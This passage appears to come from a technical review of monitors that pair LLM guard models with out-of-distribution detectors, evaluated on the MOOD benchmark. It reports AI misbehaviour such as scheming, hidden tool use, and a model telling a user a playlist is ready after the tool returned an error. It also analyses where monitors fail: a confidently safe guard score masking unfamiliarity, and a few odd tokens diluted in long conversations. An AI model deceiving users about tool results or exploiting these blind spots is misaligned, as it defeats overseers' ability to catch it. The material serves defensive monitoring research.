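The original training text of the underlying language models probably included many of these failures. Feng and colleagues argue that this matters little, because a model learns which behaviour counts as unsafe mostly in later training. They also used a language model to search the guard model's training set for each failure. The search found matches for controlling advice in 7.8% of conversations, for jailbreaks in 2.9%, and for each of the other failures in at most 1.4%. The researchers attribute most of these matches to the searching model's mistakes. Controlling advice may still be more familiar to the guard model than the other failures, since its training set contains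 harmful answers to the same kind of prompt.

### Adding an OOD score to the guard model's score

The combined monitor uses a weighted sum:

S(x) = S_guard(x) + λ S_OOD(x)

The weight λ adjusts for the different scales of the two scores. Mahalanobis distances typically run from 50 to 100, while the guard model's outputs are much smaller. Feng and colleagues choose the largest λ that does not lower recall on familiar unsafe conversations, with the threshold set to flag 1% of familiar safe ones. They use none of the seven test sets to choose the weight or the threshold.

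The stated aim is to flag a conversation if it looks either unsafe or unfamiliar, but adding the two scores doesn't quite do that. Suppose the distance is multiplied by λ = 0.1 and the threshold is 6.5. A conversation with a guard score of −1 and a distance of 80 scores 7, so the monitor flags it. One with a guard score of −6 and a distance of 120 scores only 6 and passes, although it is much further from the reference data. A guard model that confidently rates an unsafe conversation as safe can therefore cancel out a high OOD score.

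Two separate thresholds would avoid this, but they would have to share the 1% allowance for false alarms. With half of that allowance, the guard model's own average recall falls from 38.8% to 33.7%.

### Recall on familiar and unfamiliar misbehaviour

The table gives recall for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. The perplexity comes from a second copy of the model, fine-tuned on safe conversations. The Mahalanobis distance uses the guard model's own activations.

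| Misbehaviour | Guard model | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
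| Controlling advice | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

The published averages include the familiar misbehaviour in the first row. Over the seven unfamiliar kinds alone, the guard model's recall is 31.3%, and adding both detectors raises it to 39.2%. The monitors are therefore worse at catching new kinds of misbehaviour than the published averages imply, but the detectors add slightly more, about eight percentage points instead of seven.

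Flagging 1% of conversations at random would catch about 1% of any kind of misbehaviour. The monitor with both detectors did worse than that on insecure code and on missing or failed tools. Perplexity also lowered recall on both kinds of tool deception.

Feng and colleagues tried two other ways to detect unfamiliar conversations. The first was an ensemble of five guard models that used the highest of their five scores. Its average recall was 37.1%, lower than the single model's, and the five models rarely disagreed because their scores were so similar. The second was to prompt an instruction-following model to rate how certain it was about a conversation's safety. Combining this rating with the guard model gave an average recall of 41.2%. The rating alone was unreliable, with an average recall of 10.3% for Gemma 2 9B and less than 1% for four of the other five models tested.

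### A few odd tokens in a long conversation

Averaging dilutes a few odd tokens in a conversation, as it does in a prompt. If k of a conversation's n tokens are each Δ nats less likely than usual, the average negative log-likelihood rises by

kΔ/n

An extremely flattering answer has many slightly unusual tokens. If 80 tokens in a 100-token conversation are each 1 nat less likely than usual, the average negative log-likelihood per token rises by 0.8 nats. A conversation with a tool failure might have only ten unusual tokens out of 400, so even if each is 4 nats less likely than usual, the average rises by just 0.1. If the averages for safe conversations have a standard deviation of 0.3, a threshold set for 1% false alarms is about 0.7 above their mean. The gate would therefore flag the flattering answer but miss the tool failure.

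Feng and colleagues found this pattern when they examined individual tokens. In one conversation, a user asks for a pizza and the model calls a function that calculates mortgage payments. Very few of the tokens have high perplexity, even though the call makes no sense.

Checking short stretches separately, as Jain and colleagues did for prompts, might help with a case like this. It would help less when the lie is ordinary text. In another conversation, the function for creating a playlist returns an error, and the model tells the user that the playlist is ready. That sentence would be normal after a successful call. The unusual part is the error message, and a gate that reacted to it would also flag a model that honestly reported the problem. MOOD has no honest versions of these conversations, so we can't tell from its results whether a detector responds to the deception or to the setting.

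### What the guard model's activations retain

Mahalanobis distance has a different weakness, in that it helps less with unusual conversations whose activations resemble those of familiar ones. Feng and colleagues plotted the activations of a larger guard model, built on Qwen2.5-32B, along the directions in which they varied most. Familiar conversations lay mostly along a line from safe to unsafe. Flattery and controlling advice also fell near that line, and the distance score improved recall on them relatively little. Tool deception and insecure code lay further away, and the relative gains on them were much larger, though recall stayed very low.

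The likely reason is feature collapse, which Li and colleagues demonstrated with cats and dogs. A model trained to separate safe from unsafe conversations can discard other distinctions. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar effect in models trained on data from a single domain. Training compresses their features into the few directions that separate the known classes and suppresses the directions that would reveal a change of domain.

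The collapse can't be complete in MOOD, because guard training made the activations more useful. With last-token activations, the combined monitor reached 44.8% using the trained guard model and 39.4% using the original pretrained model. Feng and colleagues point out that guard training attaches the classifier to the last token, which also has access to everything before it.

However, the gain depends heavily on the choice of model and averaging method. One of the six combinations tested reached 44.8%, but the other five reached only 39.3% to 40.6%, barely above the guard model alone. The comparison used the MOOD test sets, so the 44.8% may partly reflect choosing the best of six results. A developer facing unknown misbehaviour would have no test results to guide this choice.

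### Small monitors with detectors against large ones without

In the Qwen2.5 family, a guard model with 1.5 billion parameters and both detectors had an average recall of 36.7%, while one with 32 billion parameters and no detector had 36.0%. Adding OOD detection therefore raised average recall slightly more than making the guard model about 20 times larger. It also took much less compute, since Mahalanobis distance reuses activations the guard model has already computed and perplexity needs only one more small model.

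The small monitor's lead came mostly from scheming, where its recall was 43.3% against 24.8% for the large guard model. Even without detectors, the small guard model caught 35.8% of the scheming conversations, so part of that lead does not come from OOD detection. On controlling advice, the large model had the higher recall, at 86.3% against 74.2%.

The Gemma results are less favourable. The smallest Gemma monitor, with two billion parameters and both detectors, reached 34.8%, below the 38.8% of the 9B guard model alone. The benefit of the detectors also shrank in the largest model:

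| Gemma 2 model | Guard model | With both detectors |
|---|---|---|
| 2B | 29.5% | 34.8% |
| 9B | 38.8% | 45.7% |
| 27B | 40.4% | 40.8% |

On its own, the 27B guard model did slightly better than the 9B one, so the drop came from combining it with perplexity. Feng and colleagues suspect that the 27B model needed different training settings, but the rule for choosing λ may be responsible. Adding perplexity changed the 27B model's recall by less than two percentage points on every test set, as would happen if the rule limited perplexity to a very small weight.

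### Training on more kinds of misbehaviour

A developer could instead widen the guard model's training data. Feng and colleagues tested this by training on six of the seven unfamiliar kinds of conversation and testing on the seventh, holding out each kind in turn. With Gemma 2 9B, average recall over the seven tests was 51.8%, compared with 39.2% for the original guard model with both detectors. Recall on scheming rose to 81.6%.

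The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of wider training, because the two kinds of tool deception are similar and training on one helps a model detect the other. The detectors also did better on jailbreaks, at 70.0% against 61.2%. Nobody has shown how much the detectors would add to the more widely trained guard model, which is closer to what a large developer would deploy.

Feng and colleagues conclude that varied data alone doesn't reliably solve the problem. Their main evidence is a comparison of the model trained on six kinds with the combined alarms of six models, each trained on one kind. On most test sets, the single model caught about as much as the six together, or less. But each of the six has its own 1% false alarm rate, so together they could flag up to 6% of familiar safe conversations. The single model would look better at equal false alarm rates. Insecure code remained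 difficult either way, with a recall of 1.9% after training on the other six kinds.

### Twenty Swahili examples

The 1% false alarm rate applies only to familiar safe conversations. The Swahili test mentioned earlier, which used 500 machine-translated conversations, lets us compare the monitors on unfamiliar ones.

| Monitor | Average recall | Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model | 38.8% | 0% |
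| With self-rated certainty | 41.2% | 1.1% |
| With perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis distance | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| With both detectors | 45.7% | 97.8% |
| With Mahalanobis distance, after adding 20 Swahili examples | 44.8% | 7.6% |

Perplexity achieves more than half of the gain in recall with about a ninth as many false alarms on Swahili. It may be the better choice for a service whose users write in many languages.

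It may seem surprising that 20 examples could have such an effect on a reference set of many thousands. Mahalanobis distance divides by the spread of the reference data, and a few extreme points can greatly increase the spread in a direction where the rest barely vary. If the reference set has N conversations and the developer adds m that lie at distance d in one such direction, the distance in that direction falls to about

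d / √(1 + (m/N) d²)

Suppose a reference set contains 40,000 safe conversations, and Swahili conversations lie 200 away in a direction along which the others hardly vary. Adding 20 Swahili examples to the set reduces that distance to about 44. If the remaining directions contribute 60, the total distance falls from 209 to 74, well within the usual range.

This repair works only after a shift has appeared, and only if the same shift keeps recurring, because one-off oddities would never supply 20 similar examples. Until someone has recognised the new conversations as harmless and added them, the gate will flag nearly all of them. The person checking must also be able to judge them, which in this case means reading Swahili.

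The repair would probably make harmful Swahili conversations look familiar too. Feng and colleagues report that average recall stayed at 44.8%, but their misbehaviour tests are not in Swahili. The translated conversations also keep the content of the familiar ones. Real new users would write about new subjects as well as in a new language, so 20 examples might cover less of what they write.

### Ten thousand flags for 45 bad conversations

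In the earlier example, 100 of a million conversations were bad. With 45% recall and a 1% false alarm rate, reviewers would receive 10,044 conversations, of which 45, or about one in 223, would be bad. At three minutes each, reviewing them would take about 500 hours, or about 11 hours for every bad conversation found.

The figure of 45 also depends on which kinds of misbehaviour occur. At the rates for Gemma 2 9B with both detectors, reviewers would see 70 of the 100 if all were jailbreaks, but only two if all involved hidden tool use.

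A guard model alone can reach similar recall, but with more false alarms. At a 2% false alarm rate, its average recall was 44.1%, so it would find 44 bad conversations and raise about 20,000 false alarms. The detectors therefore save reviewers about half their work on familiar traffic. But if 1% of the million conversations were harmless and as unfamiliar as the Swahili ones, a monitor using Mahalanobis distance would raise nearly 10,000 more false alarms, which would cancel the saving.

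This workload can be acceptable when a missed case could do severe or irreversible damage. If a review costs $5, finding one bad conversation costs about $1,100. That is little compared with the harm from a successful attack on a hospital's computers, but too much for most cases of flattery. The workload is also manageable when volumes are small. A company whose agents complete 5,000 tasks a day would have about 50 false alarms to review each day.

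The gate is much harder to justify if it blocks flagged conversations instead of sending them for review, because about 10,000 people would lose a legitimate answer to stop 45 bad conversations. If flagged conversations do go to review, a second automated check can reduce the human workload. If a more capable model forwarded 90% of the bad flagged conversations and 2% of the harmless ones, reviewers would see about 40 bad conversations and 200 harmless ones. They still wouldn't see the 55 bad conversations that the first gate missed.

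### Agents that ask for help

An agent can also ask for help before it acts, which matters when a mistake can't be undone. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) studied this in CoinRun, a simple video game. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. In testing it could be anywhere, and the agent tended to run past it to the right-hand wall.

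The agent could hand individual moves to an expert, a second agent trained on the new levels. Some triggers for the handoff used the agent's uncertainty about its next move. Others used Deep SVDD, an OOD detector that learns to map familiar inputs close to a central point and flags any input that lands far from it.

Every trigger did better than no help. For the same number of help requests, Deep SVDD did better than the uncertainty triggers when it used the agent's internal activations, but only slightly better when it used the raw image. Asking at random moments did about as well as Deep SVDD with activations, and clearly better than the uncertainty triggers.

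With the uncertainty triggers, the agent mostly asked for help at the right-hand wall, after it had missed the coin. Random requests came earlier, when the expert could still guide the agent to the coin. A threshold set to trigger requests on 20% of steps in the training levels also triggered them on about 20% of steps in the new levels, so the request rate gave little sign that anything had changed.

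To test whether better timing was possible, Trinh and colleagues trained two request policies directly on the new levels. The policy that received the game's image asked for help on 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it was absent. The policy that received only the agent's activations asked more often when the coin was absent, and seemed to react to ledges instead. The researchers conclude that the agent's activations don't represent the coin, because the agent never needed to detect it during training. If so, no OOD score computed from those activations could detect that the coin had moved.

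*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 19 environments, including grid mazes, video games and robot-arm tasks. Each request for help reduced the agent's reward, and the researchers averaged the results over several penalty sizes. The agent had no access to the expert or the new conditions before the test, so the researchers chose a threshold by simulating the problem with a deliberately undertrained agent as the novice and the normal agent as its expert.

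Triggers based on the agent's logits, including energy, significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments. No method was best in more than three environments, and random requests again beat more sophisticated methods in several. Deep SVDD came close to the best achievable result in a maze with deadly lava, but on the robot-arm tasks every trigger fell well short of policies trained on the test conditions.

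This is only weak evidence against OOD triggers in general, because Danesh and colleagues tested one detector with its default settings. Their appendix also describes the agent as asking for help when the anomaly score is below the threshold, the opposite of the rule in the main text. If the code followed the appendix, the agent asked for help in its most familiar situations.

The success of random requests doesn't carry over directly to conversation monitoring. A game has many steps, so an agent that asks for help at random will often get it in time. A conversation monitor may make only one decision per conversation. At a 1% rate, random flags would find about one of the 100 bad conversations, while the MOOD monitor finds 45. Random selection is still a useful baseline, because the same monitor did worse than random selection on two kinds of misbehaviour.

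*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, an agent can learn to do well by asking for help, even when some mistakes are permanent. The agent's regret (the reward it loses compared with a good policy) and its number of requests both grow more slowly than the number of steps. If requests grew with the square root of the number of steps, it would ask 1,000 times in a million steps and 10,000 times in 100 million.

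Such guarantees require the agent to transfer what it has learned from one situation to another. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) assumes that an action the mentor called safe in one situation is probably safe in a similar one. The agent can then use distance alone to decide when to ask, much as a nearest-neighbour OOD detector does.

The assumption holds only if situations that are close together call for similar actions. The CoinRun agent's activations would violate it, because two levels that differ only in the coin's position could look identical but require different moves. Distance in a text embedding can fail in the same way when a harmless request and a dangerous one differ by a single word.
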